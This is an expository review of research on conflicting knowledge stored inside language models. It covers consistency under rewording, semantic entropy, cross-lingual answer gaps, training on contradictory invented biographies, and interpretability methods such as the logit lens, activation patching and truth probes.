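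The problem is greater with Wikipedia. Hou and colleagues point out that developers usually remove the editors' warning tags when preparing Wikipedia text for training, so models learn the contradictory statements without the warnings. In their closed-book test, the models gave at least one of the two conflicting answers 37.5–60.4% of the time. When such a model sides with one passage, it may be repeating what it remembers. It may even have learned both versions, in which case the conflict also exists in its memory.

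Using pages published after a model's training ended avoids this problem for new events, but a new page may still repeat old facts. A few models, such as Pythia, have public training data that researchers can search.

Real documents also differ in many ways at once. A fact-checking article tends to be assertive, to address the claim directly and to appear after the claim was made, so any of these could explain a model's preference for such articles. Hagström and colleagues say that their correlations do not establish causes. Wan and colleagues' edits come closer to establishing them, especially the small edits that leave the rest of the page unchanged. Having a model rewrite a whole page in technical language is less informative, because it can change the arguments as well as the style.

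## Asking the model the same question many times

When a model answers with no passage in its context, any disagreement between its answers must come from its weights, the wording of the question or the random sampling of tokens. Researchers have to infer from the pattern of answers whether the model has learned two competing facts, one fact that it recalls unreliably, or nothing.

### Rewording the question

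In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, an early study of this kind, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) tested whether rewording a sentence changed the answers of BERT and similar models, which fill in a missing word. They collected 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations. "Seinfeld originally aired on ___" and "Seinfeld premiered on ___" express the same relation, so a consistent model should name the same network for both. The models could choose only from a list of possible answers for each relation, which made the task easier.

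Their consistency score is the share of wording pairs that receive the same answer. Four wordings make six pairs, so a model that answers NBC to three and ABC to the fourth scores 50%. They left out relations with several right answers, such as which countries border Greece, because "Albania" and "Bulgaria" do not contradict each other.

The larger version of BERT gave the same answer on 61.1% of pairs. It was right under at least one wording for 65.7% of the facts, but under every wording for only 29.5%. Consistency alone shows little about knowledge, since a program that always named the most common answer for each relation was perfectly consistent but right 23.1% of the time.

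BERT was inconsistent partly because it hadn't learned some of the facts. Its answers agreed on 65.2% of pairs for facts that it got right at least once, compared with 48.1% for facts that it never got right. Even for the facts it seemed to have learned, its answers disagreed on about a third of the pairs.

### Right under one wording or under all

Much newer models are still sensitive to wording. Faghih and colleagues reworded questions from SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions, and found that GPT-4.1's grade (correct, incorrect or not attempted) differed between wordings on 29.7% of them. Its accuracy was 38.3% on the original questions and averaged 37.4% across all the wordings, barely changing because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

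Faghih and colleagues also compare the share of questions a model gets right under at least one wording with the share it gets right under all of them. They interpret the gap as knowledge the model has but does not reliably retrieve. Lucky guesses also widen this gap. If a model guesses at random between two answers, independently for each wording, it has a 97% chance of being right at least once in five wordings.

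The results for small models show that how often a model's grade changes may reveal little about conflict. Qwen3 1.7B's grade changed on 47.2% of the SimpleQA questions, but it answered only about 1% of them correctly, so it must mostly have alternated between wrong answers and declining to answer. Llama 3.1 8B's grade changed on just 4.2% of the questions, but it declined to answer nearly all of them.

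The researchers then had models reword each question before answering. Six of seven models gave more correct answers, which the researchers see as a partial recovery of hidden knowledge. For some models, a greater willingness to answer explains the result at least as well. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. GPT-4.1's results are better evidence of recovery, since its correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8% and its wrong answers hardly changed.

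### Semantic entropy

Rewording tests usually compare one answer per wording. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, instead uses many answers to the same question. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) outlines the calculation, which has four steps:

1. Ask the question several times with random sampling switched on.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. A second model can do this by checking whether each answer implies the other, so that "Sucre" and "The city of Sucre" end up together.
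3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group *j* to get *p*ⱼ. A simpler version uses the group's share of the samples.
4. Compute −Σ *p*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ over all the groups.

With ten samples, the simpler version and natural logarithms, the results are:

| Ten answers | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | −1 × log 1 | 0 |
| Nine of one, one of another | −(0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1) | 0.33 |
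| Five of one, five of another | −2 × 0.5 log 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Ten different answers | −10 × 0.1 log 0.1 | 2.30 |

Ten samples give only a rough estimate. A model that gives one answer 90% of the time has a 35% chance of giving it in all ten samples, and its measured entropy would then be 0 instead of 0.33.

*Semantic Energy* (2025) points out that a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has an entropy of zero. In some datasets, the answer was wrong in nearly half of the cases where all the samples agreed. Missing these errors is a serious flaw in an error detector, but it matters less in a test for intra-memory conflict, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer shows no sign of conflict.

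High entropy is harder to interpret. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* notes that a question with several valid answers can produce high entropy even when the model knows them all. The grouping step can also separate compatible answers, such as "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century". *MAQA* (2024) found that uncertainty measures performed worse on questions with several right answers.

### Two learned answers or a guess

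Semantic entropy is calculated only from the sizes of the groups of answers, so it can be the same for a model that has learned two answers and one that is guessing. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Bolivia answers "La Paz" five times and "Sucre" five times. It has probably learned that the government sits in La Paz and that the constitution names Sucre as the capital. If it says five times that an obscure footballer was left-footed and five times that he was right-footed, it may know nothing about him. Semantic entropy is 0.69 in both cases.

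*Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) makes the same distinction in general terms. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the data, as when a question is ambiguous. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to measure the two separately by fixing how the model interprets the question:

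H(*Y* | *X*) = I(*Y*; *C* | *X*) + E[H(*Y* | *X*, *C*)]

Here *X* is the question, *Y* is the answer and *C* is one interpretation of the question. The left side is the total entropy. The first term on the right is the part due to differences between interpretations, and the second is the average entropy that remains once the interpretation is fixed.

If the model always answers "La Paz" when asked for the seat of government and "Sucre" when asked for the constitutional capital, its answers no longer vary once the question is clarified, so the first term is the full 0.69. Clarifying the question about the footballer doesn't reduce the variation in the answers, so there the second term accounts for all of it.

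This method identifies ambiguity, but it cannot distinguish conflict from ignorance. Wikipedia gives both 1515 and 1492 as the year François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the duchy of Châtellerault. A model that had learned both dates would still split 5–5 between them after the question specified the man and the duchy. That split would look the same as the guess about the footballer.

Open-ended questions make it easier to tell conflicting memories from guesses, because guesses tend to scatter while two learned answers keep recurring. A question with only two possible answers hides this difference. Even two recurring answers could be default guesses, such as London and New York for any unknown birthplace. The experimenter can check for this by asking the same question about invented people and seeing whether the same two answers come up.

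### Facts that change or that people dispute

If conflicting training text causes intra-memory conflict, it should be most common for facts that have changed or that people dispute. Marjanović and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 5,689 questions. They call a fact's tendency to vary over time or with viewpoint its dynamicity, and estimated it from the editing history of Wikipedia and Wikidata, a related database of facts:

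- **Static facts (2,500 questions).** Wikidata's editors had never changed the recorded answer.
- **Temporal facts (2,495).** The editors had changed the answer more than once, and up to 23 times.
- **Disputed facts (694).** In articles that Wikipedia lists as controversial, one editor had replaced a word and another had changed it back.

The static and temporal questions came from PopQA. A language model wrote the disputed questions, and annotators removed vandalism, obvious misinformation and cases where the two answers meant the same thing. The annotators often disagreed about what to keep (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement), so some of the disputes may not be real.

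Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B answered each question with no passage and then with each of two passages. For static and temporal facts, one passage was a Wikipedia extract containing the recorded answer, and the other was the same extract with the answer replaced by a similar name. For disputed facts, the passages were the two editors' versions.

Marjanović and colleagues counted a model as persuaded if it gave the passage's answer only after reading the passage. The table gives the share of trials that ended in persuasion, then the share that ended in retention.

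| Facts | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 78.4% / 6.2% | 70.5% / 5.4% | 61.5% / 6.9% |
| Temporal | 61.0% / 9.4% | 51.6% / 7.0% | 44.8% / 7.5% |
| Disputed | 63.8% / 9.4% | 62.5% / 6.5% | 59.5% / 7.4% |

Context had less effect on all three models' answers about temporal facts than about static ones. Augenstein, the study's senior author, concludes that retrieval is least likely to update the facts that change most often. This would be a serious problem for developers who use retrieval to keep a model current.

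However, retention explains little of the difference. For Llama 2, persuasion was 17.5 percentage points lower on temporal facts than on static ones, but retention was only 3.2 points higher. Judging from the published accuracy figures, answers that matched neither the passage nor the model's closed-book answer rose from about 9% of trials to about 24%. A model that was relying on what it had learned should have repeated its closed-book answer. Perhaps the passages about temporal facts were harder to read, for example because they named both old and new answers.

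The models also knew few of these facts. Closed-book accuracy was between 7% and 13% on the static and temporal questions, which means many questions tested ignorance more than conflict. Some wrong answers about temporal facts may once have been correct, but this can't explain why accuracy was almost as low on static facts, which had never changed.

Marjanović and colleagues next examined what predicted persuasion, measured by how far a passage shifts a model's sampled answers. They adapted this measure from Du and colleagues' persuasion score. For Llama 2 on temporal facts, the score's correlation with the number of edits was −0.27, so passages tended to have less effect on facts with more edits, but edit counts accounted for only about 7% of the variation. The score's correlation with semantic entropy was 0.003, indicating no detectable linear relationship, and in the other two models the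 relationship between entropy and persuasion was inconsistent.

The entropy results also only partly support the idea that models give more conflicting answers about dynamic facts. Mistral's closed-book entropy was higher for temporal and disputed facts than for static ones. But Llama 2's was slightly lower for temporal facts than for static ones (17.4 versus 17.7), and Qwen2's was about the same for disputed and static facts.

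These values are far above 2.30 because the study used a different formula. It averages the negative log probabilities of the groups without weighting them by probability, so a rare answer counts as much as a common one. Longer answers also tend to raise the score, because each additional token lowers the probability of the whole answer. This way of measuring entropy may partly explain the lack of a correlation with persuasion.

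### Popularity against edit counts

In 2026, Jeripity Venkata repeated the comparison between popularity and edit counts and got a different result. The study used the 450 PopQA questions from its experiments with false sentences and looked up how many times each subject's Wikidata entry had been edited. Across five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, models were much less likely to follow the false sentence when the subject was more popular (regression coefficient −0.92), but edit counts did not predict whether they followed it (coefficient 0.02, *p* = 0.89).

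The two studies drew on the same collection but selected different facts. Marjanović and colleagues chose their temporal questions because the answers had changed on Wikidata. Jeripity Venkata sampled by popularity and got mostly stable facts, such as who directed a film. The model probably did not learn several versions of an answer that never changed, even if editors often revised the rest of the entry.

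Marjanović and colleagues counted changes to the particular fact in the question, while Jeripity Venkata counted all revisions to the subject's entry. For a question about Rand Paul's father, for example, Jeripity Venkata's count includes edits about Paul's career. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that this broader count may have hidden a real effect and suggests repeating the test on facts that change.

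The 2026 result therefore does not refute the earlier one. It shows that how well a model knows a stable fact matters more than how often the subject's database entry is edited. Settling the disagreement would require counting edits to each individual fact, testing the same models on both stable and changing facts, and including only questions for which the models have a stored answer.

### Sorting answers into five statuses

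Entropy reduces all the answers to one number, so it can hide a pattern that would distinguish conflict from ignorance. *KScope* compares two models answering a question with three options. One is divided mainly between two of them, choosing the options 45%, 45% and 10% of the time. The other clearly favors one, with 60%, 20% and 20%. Their entropies are still almost equal, at about 0.95 with natural logarithms.

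The method therefore classifies the whole distribution of answers. These invented examples show its five knowledge statuses, with 100 answers to each question and A as the correct option:

| A | B | C | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 20 | Consistent correct |
| 45 | 45 | 10 | Conflicting correct |
| 36 | 33 | 31 | Absent |
| 7 | 48 | 45 | Conflicting wrong |
| 5 | 10 | 85 | Consistent wrong |

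A series of statistical tests assigns the status:

1. **Are most answers invalid?** If significantly more than half are refusals or fall outside the options, the knowledge is absent.
2. **Could the model be guessing evenly?** If the counts do not differ significantly from equal shares, the knowledge is absent.
3. **Which two options lead?** The method tests whether a pair of options tied for first place would fit the counts better than an even guess. If several pairs pass, it keeps the one that fits best. If none does, the knowledge is absent.
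4. **Does one of the two beat the other?** If the difference is significant, the knowledge is consistent. Otherwise, it is conflicting.

The researchers sampled 100 answers per question, spread over 20 rewordings, and had the models reason step by step. They tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, on two medical question sets and two general ones. The models' knowledge was more often consistent, whether right or wrong, than conflicting. When it conflicted, the correct answer was usually one of the two most common answers. Larger models in each family more often had consistent, correct knowledge.

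The statuses also helped predict how models used a passage that supported the correct answer. Shortening the passage while keeping its content made models more likely to adopt that answer for every status except consistent wrong. For that status, naming a credible source and telling the model to prioritize the passage worked better. This suggests that a stable wrong answer differs from a guess, although the instruction may have made models comply without changing what they accepted.

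These labels depend on the number of samples as well as on the model. If 100 answers split 52, 43 and 5 among three options, the gap between the top two is not significant and the status is conflicting. With 1,000 answers in the same proportions, the gap is significant and the status is consistent. "Consistent" therefore means that one answer has a statistically detectable lead, even if the model often gives another.

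Conflicting status does not prove that the model has learned two answers either. GPT-4o wrote the wrong options for the general questions, and a model that could rule out one wrong option might guess evenly between the remaining two options. Pooling the 20 rewordings also hides how the answers vary. The model may give both answers to every wording, which sampling could explain, or it may always give one answer to some wordings and the other to the rest, which would show that the wording decides the answer.

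### Different answers in different languages

Translation is a more drastic form of rewording. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* tested six models closed-book on 898 PopQA questions in ten languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 59.9% correctly in English and 40.1% in Chinese, so it was right in English and wrong in Chinese on at least 19.8% of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 43.5% in English to 15.4% in Bengali.

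The study treats such gaps in accuracy as a sign that a model's memories differ by language. But lower accuracy in Chinese could mean either that the model has a conflicting answer in Chinese or that it fails to recall the answer it gives in English. Telling these apart would require checking whether the model gives the same wrong answer each time it is asked in Chinese.

*Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used repeated sampling to test whether a model's answers are only more scattered in a second language or whether the model favors a different answer there. Suppose a model always gives answer A in the language it learned the fact in. If it gives A 40% of the time in the second language and six other answers 10% each, single answers in the two languages match 40% of the time, but with enough samples A will be the most common answer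 in both. If it instead gives A 40% of the time and B 60%, single answers still match 40% of the time, but the most common answers will differ. Taking more samples therefore closes the gap in the first case and widens it in the second.

The researchers sampled ten answers per question from GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and DeepSeek-R1. Combining the answers reduced the differences between languages. The researchers estimate that greater variation among answers explains the difference on about 90% of items in one collection and 95% in another. When a model was confident in the original language, its answers in other languages usually agreed.

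One question, based on a Hindi Wikipedia page, was when the organization Kreeda Bharti was founded. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the correct year, 1992, in Hindi but often gave wrong years in Hebrew. The wrong years were spread around 1992, which suggests poor recall of a single fact.

The same question also shows how switching sampling off can mislead. At its normal settings, Gemini gave years that averaged 1991.7, with a typical spread of about eight years. At a sampling temperature of zero, it answered 1986 every time. An experimenter who used only temperature zero could have mistaken one point in a wide spread for a firmly stored wrong date. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* used a temperature of 0.01, and Faghih and colleagues also switched sampling off, so some of the conflicting answers in both studies may also be single points from wide spreads.

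Names seem to cause much of the difficulty. When Piratla and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 models on questions that were translated except for the names, the gap between languages shrank by 60–70%. A model that recovers a fact when given a more familiar spelling had probably stored the fact once and failed to connect the translated name to it.

But these results do not rule out separate, incompatible memories. The first collection contains only facts from Wikipedia pages that exist in one language, so the models were unlikely to have been trained on a conflicting version in another language. The 90% estimate also relies on a program that compares the meanings of whole answers, which may miss a difference in one name or date. A stronger test would use facts on which the Chinese and English versions of Wikipedia disagree. If a model consistently gave the Chinese version's answer in Chinese and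 the English version's answer in English, separate memories would be the best explanation.

### Patterns that suggest competing facts

The best evidence that a model holds competing facts is that it keeps giving two incompatible answers and rarely gives other plausible ones. In the Châtellerault example, a model that held both dates would mostly answer 1515 or 1492 when asked an open-ended question in a fresh conversation each time. It would still give both dates when the question specified which man and which duchy, but those dates would not dominate its answers to similar questions about invented nobles.

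If the model gives both dates in response to the same wording, the wording cannot explain the difference. If each wording reliably produces a different date, the model can probably state both, but it may be responding to associations with particular words. The experimenter can test this with new wordings that avoid those words. In either case, a single answer of 1492 in ten samples is weak evidence.

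If a model gives scattered answers to a question but consistently favors one when the question uses a more familiar language or spelling, it has probably learned an answer but recalls it poorly, rather than never having learned one. If each answer fits a different, more specific version of the question, the model has learned two compatible facts. For example, La Paz is Bolivia's seat of government, and Sucre is its constitutional capital.

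None of these studies combined all the checks. Their results suggest that competing facts explain only a minority of inconsistent answers, since *KScope* found conflicting knowledge less often than consistent knowledge, and Piratla and colleagues attributed most differences between languages to scatter. Neither study focused on facts likely to appear in two versions in the training text, so both may underestimate how common such conflicts are for changing or disputed facts.

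Even a model that passed every check would hold competing facts only in the sense that it could state both. If it answered 1515 and 1492 about equally often, it would not believe either date in the working sense of "believe".

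## Training on contradictory facts and looking inside the model

When a model gives two dates for the same event, an outsider usually cannot check whether its training text contained both, but an experimenter who wrote that text knows. Suppose a model is trained on two biographies of an invented man that name different universities, and no other text about him exists. If its answers split between those two universities, the contradiction explains the split, because a model that had failed to learn about him would name other universities as well. The experimenter can also train a matching model on only one of the biographies to see what changes without the contradiction.

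This kind of research requires access to a model's weights, so most of it uses small open models.

### A thousand people with two biographies

In 2026, Pham and colleagues wrote biographies of 2,000 invented people and gave 1,000 of them a second biography with a different university or employer. Niels Cavalli, for example, attended the University of Ukopnwm in one version and the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. They built these names from random letters so that the models could not have learned anything about them before. Each name begins with a different token, so the first token after "University of" shows which university the model is naming.

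They further trained four models on all 3,000 biographies: GPT-2 XL (released in 2019, with 1.5 billion parameters), OPT 2.7B (2022), Llama 3.2 1B (2024) and Qwen3 4B (2025). They also trained a clean version of each model on the same people, leaving out the second biographies.

With sampling switched off, the models gave the second biography's answer for about half of the 1,000 people.

### Reading the answer layer by layer

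A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which adds to an internal state. After the last layer, an output step turns that state into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same output step to the state after an earlier layer, such as layer 30, and gives the probabilities as if the model had stopped there. Repeating this at every layer shows how the prediction develops.

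Pham and colleagues calculated the entropy of these probabilities in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Entropy fell at the same pace in the clean and contradictory versions until about layer 40. It then kept falling towards 0 in the clean version but rose towards 1 in the contradictory one, which means probability had moved to competing answers. The other three models showed a similar pattern near their final layers.

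The logit lens can't establish the researchers' conclusion that the model settles on a prediction early and encounters the conflicting fact only at the end. It shows when information has reached a form the output step can read, but the same information may have been present earlier in another form. *Memory vs. Context?* applied the logit lens to its 31 models, with a false sentence about a capital in the context. In every model family, the remembered capital and the false one separated clearly only in the second half of the network. Late separation may therefore be typical of how models turn facts into words, whether the conflict is within memory or between memory and a passage. The comparison with the clean version does show that the contradictory biographies caused the extra uncertainty.

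### Switching the answer

The logit lens only observes the model. To find out which parts determine the answer, researchers use activation patching, which has three steps:

1. Run the model on one prompt and save the output of a single component.
2. Run it on the prompt of interest, but replace that component's output with the saved one.
3. Let the later layers compute as usual, and check whether the answer has changed.

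Pham and colleagues patched attention, the part of each layer that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. When a model gave the second biography's answer, they tried to switch it to the first biography's by replacing the attention output with one saved from another run. The saved output came either from a prompt about another person whose university was the wanted answer or from the clean version of the model reading the same prompt. The clean version is the better source because the person and the wording stay the same.

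Each attention layer has several heads, so the researchers also intervened on individual heads. They chose heads that contributed strongly to one of the two answers but not to the other. In one test, they switched off the heads that supported the second answer. In another, they amplified the heads that supported the first answer using JuICE, a method from Li, Chen and Tong's *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025).

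They repeated the tests on facts from DynamicQA, the collection of stable, changing and disputed facts. They first trained the models on 2,000 of its texts, half of them contradictory. The table gives the share of answers that switched, first for the invented people and then for the real facts.

| Model | Patch the best single layer from the clean version | Switch off heads for the second answer | Amplify heads for the first answer |
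|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4% / 14.1% | 66.9% / 41.0% | 98.3% / 77.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 61.9% / 42.5% | 84.0% / 40.9% | 98.8% / 73.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | 66.5% / 30.3% | 99.4% / 51.1% | 99.8% / 87.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 58.6% / 27.4% | 81.7% / 20.3% | 97.0% / 55.5% |

Patching from the clean version brings in an answer from a different model. If the answer switches, this shows that the layer can decide the outcome, but not that the contradictory model had stored the first university itself. Switching heads off is better evidence that it had, because it adds nothing from outside. With the heads that supported the second answer switched off, the models gave the first biography's answer in 67–99% of cases. Picking at random from the 25 invented universities or 32 companies would have been right only about 3–4% of the time, so these models had stored both versions.

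The interventions worked less well on real facts. Pham and colleagues suggest that this is because the competing answers had already appeared many times in the models' original training data, in ways that nobody controlled. Fewer heads also supported only one of the two answers. Another likely reason is that the scoring was stricter for real facts, where the whole name had to match, than for invented people, where a switch in the first token was enough. The contradictions about real facts were also partly artificial, since the researchers made the contradictory texts by swapping in the alternative answer.

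### No single conflict circuit found

To test whether a model has a fixed set of heads that settles every conflict between stored facts, Pham and colleagues patched only the heads that ranked among the top contributors in at least half of the conflicts. This switched 4.7% of answers about invented people in GPT-2 XL, 33.1% in OPT, 46.9% in Llama and 51.5% in Qwen3. On real facts, the rates were between 2.8% and 29.3%.

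They conclude that a universal circuit is unlikely. On their account, separate circuits retrieve the competing facts, and the prompt determines which produces the stronger signal. They add that a finer search could find a shared circuit. The rates for Llama and Qwen3 are high enough to take that possibility seriously, although heads that help recall *any* university would produce the same result even if they played no role in conflict.

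The experiment left out the feed-forward parts of each layer, which earlier research had linked to storing facts. Its results are therefore better evidence of how a model retrieves competing facts than of where it stores them.

### Which source a trained model prefers

The two biographies of Niels Cavalli were equally credible. In *Formality is Favored*, Li and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B preferred newspaper-style biographies to novel-style ones. It did so on 64.8% of test statements even when the statements were written in the style of a novel, so it was not just matching their style. The model also preferred correctly spelled biographies to badly spelled ones, on 59.5% of test statements. In the Pythia models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size.

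To find out where such preferences come from, the researchers attributed biographies to two groups of invented newspapers. For some people, they added biographies with no source and varied how often these agreed with each group. They then tested the model on different people, for whom each group had a single biography and nothing else favored either version. When the unsourced biographies had supported both groups equally, the model showed almost no preference. When most of them had supported one group, it preferred that group's claims about the new people too.

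The same procedure could undo a preference from the original training. Llama 2's preference for newspaper-style biographies over novel-style ones disappeared when both had equal support, and reversed when support favored the novel style nine to one.

A model can therefore learn which kinds of source tend to agree with the rest of its training text, and use that when two sources contradict each other. This is sensible if most sources are right, but a widely copied error makes its sources look reliable. The researchers tested this only in fine-tuning and did not show that ordinary pre-training creates preferences in the same way.

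### How training text shapes trust in a passage

Training text also affects whether a model follows a passage that contradicts its memory. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, trained an eight-layer model from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people. Throughout training, they tested whether the model could recall a fact about a familiar person, whether it could read a fact about an unfamiliar person from a passage, and whether it relied on memory or the passage when the passage contained altered facts.

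One experiment varied how often a fact appeared within a document. The model can predict the first mention of a person's birthday only from memory, but it can copy later mentions from the earlier text. Repetition within documents therefore encourages the model to learn to use its context.

| Training text | What the model learned | When passage and memory conflicted |
|---|---|---|
| Each fact once per document | To recall facts, but not to read them from a passage | It gave the remembered answer |
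| Each fact twice, always consistent | Both | It followed the passage, even on facts it knew well |
| Each fact twice, with 1% of the earlier mentions altered | Both at first, but its reading accuracy later fell to 31.5% | It followed the passage early in training and memory later |
| The same 1%, with some people far more common than others | Both, with a final reading accuracy of 84.0% | It followed memory for the most common people and the passage for the rarest |

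The researchers attribute the effect of the altered facts to a limit on how accurate copying can be. If 1% of the earlier mentions are wrong, copying from the context can be right at most about 99% of the time. Once the model recalls a fact more reliably than that, recall is more accurate than copying. But a model that can recall every fact gets little further practice at copying, and its ability to copy declines. People who appear rarely in the training data prevent this decline, because the model never learns their facts well enough to stop using the context.

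Without the altered facts, the model mostly followed the passage, however confident it was in its own answer. With 1% altered, its preference for memory rose clearly with its confidence. Wu and colleagues had found a similar link between confidence and retention in commercial models, and this experiment shows one way training could produce it. Kim and colleagues report the same dynamics in the pre-training of real language models.

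Two models can therefore recall a fact equally well but differ in how often they retain it when a passage contradicts it, because one was trained on cleaner documents. A low retention rate may reflect how reliable the training text was rather than how well the model learned the fact.

### Memory heads and context heads

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of a model that handle conflicts between its memory and a passage in the prompt. They gave GPT-2 XL and GPT-J inputs such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?", using only countries whose capitals the models knew.

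The researchers first blocked the flow of information between parts of the input. They found that information about the question reached the last token first. In later layers, the last token drew "Paris" mainly from the country's name and "Rome" mainly from the false sentence. Some attention heads, which they called memory heads, mostly brought in the remembered capital. Others, which they called context heads, mostly brought in the stated one.

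To measure how much a head *h* contributes to the passage's answer, they ran the model on a second version of the input in which a meaningless token replaced "Rome". They then returned to the original input and swapped in only that head's output from the second version, keeping the other heads fixed. The score is the average, over many questions, of

*S*(*h*) = [p(Rome) − p(Paris)] − [p′(Rome) − p′(Paris)]

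Here p is the probability before the swap and p′ is the probability after it. If Rome's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and Paris's rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the score is 0.3 − (−0.1) = 0.4, so the head had been raising Rome's probability relative to Paris's.

Removing the heads that worked against memory raised the share of remembered answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, averaged over eight models with up to 13 billion parameters. Removing the heads that worked against the context raised the share of passage answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. Removing heads chosen using questions about capitals also affected answers about other facts, though often less. For questions about which country something belongs to, GPT-2 XL's share of remembered answers rose only from 37.2% to 50.9%.

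An instruction could not have the same effect in these older models. When the prompt told GPT-2 XL to answer from memory, the share of remembered capitals in its answers fell from 59.2% to 12.5%. The model still stored the capitals, so an experimenter who relied on the instruction would have badly underestimated how many it had stored.

Jin and colleagues also gave GPT-2 XL one sentence that agreed with its memory and one that did not. The model answered with the remembered capital 97.6% of the time, but when it did, it copied the name from the agreeing sentence instead of recalling it. In experiments where models prefer the passage that matches their closed-book answer, memory may therefore influence which passage the model picks, while the answer itself comes from the text.

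### Heads that change role

The same head can favor memory in one conflict and the passage in another. Li, Chen and Tong found this in Gemma 2B when they replaced the single false sentence with a coherent paragraph that supported the same false claim. They took the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the passage's answer in the single-sentence test. With the paragraph, removing one of these heads lowered that probability by 0.17 and raised the probability of the remembered answer by 0.09. Removing another lowered the first by 0.13 and raised the second by 0.07.

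Removing many heads together could also work less well than removing a few, even if each removal helped on its own. In the paragraph test, the unaltered model gave the remembered answer a probability of 0.03. Removing the single most helpful head to remove raised this to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Removing a head changes the input to later heads, and a head's role depends on its input.

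The researchers show how one head can do both jobs with a simplified two-layer model. In training, it learns to recall facts (China's capital is Beijing) and to copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. A single head in the second layer can serve both tasks. If an input calls for both at once, the model gives the remembered answer when

exp(*C*₂) · *C*₄ > exp(*C*₁) · *C*₃

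and the copied answer when the inequality is reversed. *C*₂ and *C*₁ are how strongly the head attends to the subject of the fact and to the word it could copy. *C*₄ and *C*₃ are how strongly it then promotes the corresponding answers. Nothing in the head compares the two claims or checks which is true. The stronger signal wins.

JuICE, a method for controlling these attention heads, runs the model twice. It saves the outputs of selected heads on the first run and adds scaled copies of them on the second, so that changes to early heads cannot distort the signals from later ones. It uses only heads that help in every type of conflict tested.

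In Gemma 2B, false paragraphs reduced average accuracy across six kinds of fact from 78.1% to 0.2%. With the paragraphs still in the context, JuICE raised accuracy to 73.4%, while an instruction to answer from memory raised it to only 10.5%. Almost all the facts that the model could state without a passage were therefore still recoverable after it had read a persuasive false one. JuICE could also make the model follow its context more often.

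### Truth probes and claims from a passage

Truth probes test whether a model's internal states mark an answer as true, whereas switching an answer shows only that the model can produce it. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B's internal states as it read true and false statements about cities, chemical elements, inventors and similar subjects. They then tested the same probes on claims whose truth depended on a text in the prompt.

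The test material included science questions with a supporting passage, yes/no questions about a paragraph, and news article summaries, some of which contained invented details. The probes separated correct from incorrect answers better than chance, and were generally more accurate when the prompt included answer options or worked examples. Bao and colleagues conclude that probes trained on stored facts also detect whether a statement is true according to a given text.

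However, the passages in the question sets were mostly true, so a probe that tracked only what the model had learned in training could also score above chance on them. The news summaries are a better test, since the model is less likely to have memorized the details of one article. Separating the two explanations would require passages with planted false claims. If a passage states that London is the capital of Poland, a probe that tracks the passage should rate "London" as true, and one that tracks memory should rate it as false.

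Herrmann and Levinstein had found that truth probes failed on sentences with "not" in them, and treated this as a problem with the probes. In the same study, Bao and colleagues attribute it mainly to the models. Probes trained on affirmative sentences did better than chance on the negated versions for none of the six subjects in Llama 2 7B, four in Llama 3.1 8B, and all six in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. This is progress on the coherence condition for belief, though better than chance is a weak standard.

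The study did not test whether the model uses what the probes detect.

### What a readable or switchable answer proves

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, give an example of information that a model retains but cannot use. They trained Qwen3 4B on 20 invented facts in sequence. One was that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. When the training only repeated each statement, the final model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19 facts, compared with 46% when the training used varied examples of each fact.

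They then looked at facts on which the repeatedly trained model failed every question. Training on such a fact had raised the log-probability of the sentence that stated it, and a median of 69% of that increase remained at the end. Most of the wrong answers contained material from a fact learned later. The weights therefore still carried a trace of the earlier fact, but the model could hardly be said to believe it. Part of the trace may have been a general familiarity with sentences of this kind, which later training would have maintained.

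The same caution applies to the internal signs of conflict that Yang and colleagues found for disagreeing passages.

Interventions are stronger evidence because they show that a component affects the answer. In the biography study, they show that the models stored two incompatible facts, which repeated questioning alone could not establish. But a model with two evenly matched answers does not believe either one. The clean version of the model, which moved steadily towards one answer, comes much closer to having a belief about Niels Cavalli.

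How hard it is to change a model's answer might be a useful measure of belief. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) reports that a model's internal states can predict whether repeating a claim in the context will change its answer. Repetition changes only some answers, and its effect levels off as repetitions increase. An answer that stays the same however often the claim is repeated is a better candidate for belief than one that changes after a single repetition. But it could also stay the same because the model uses its context poorly, as the eight-layer model did once it no longer needed the context.

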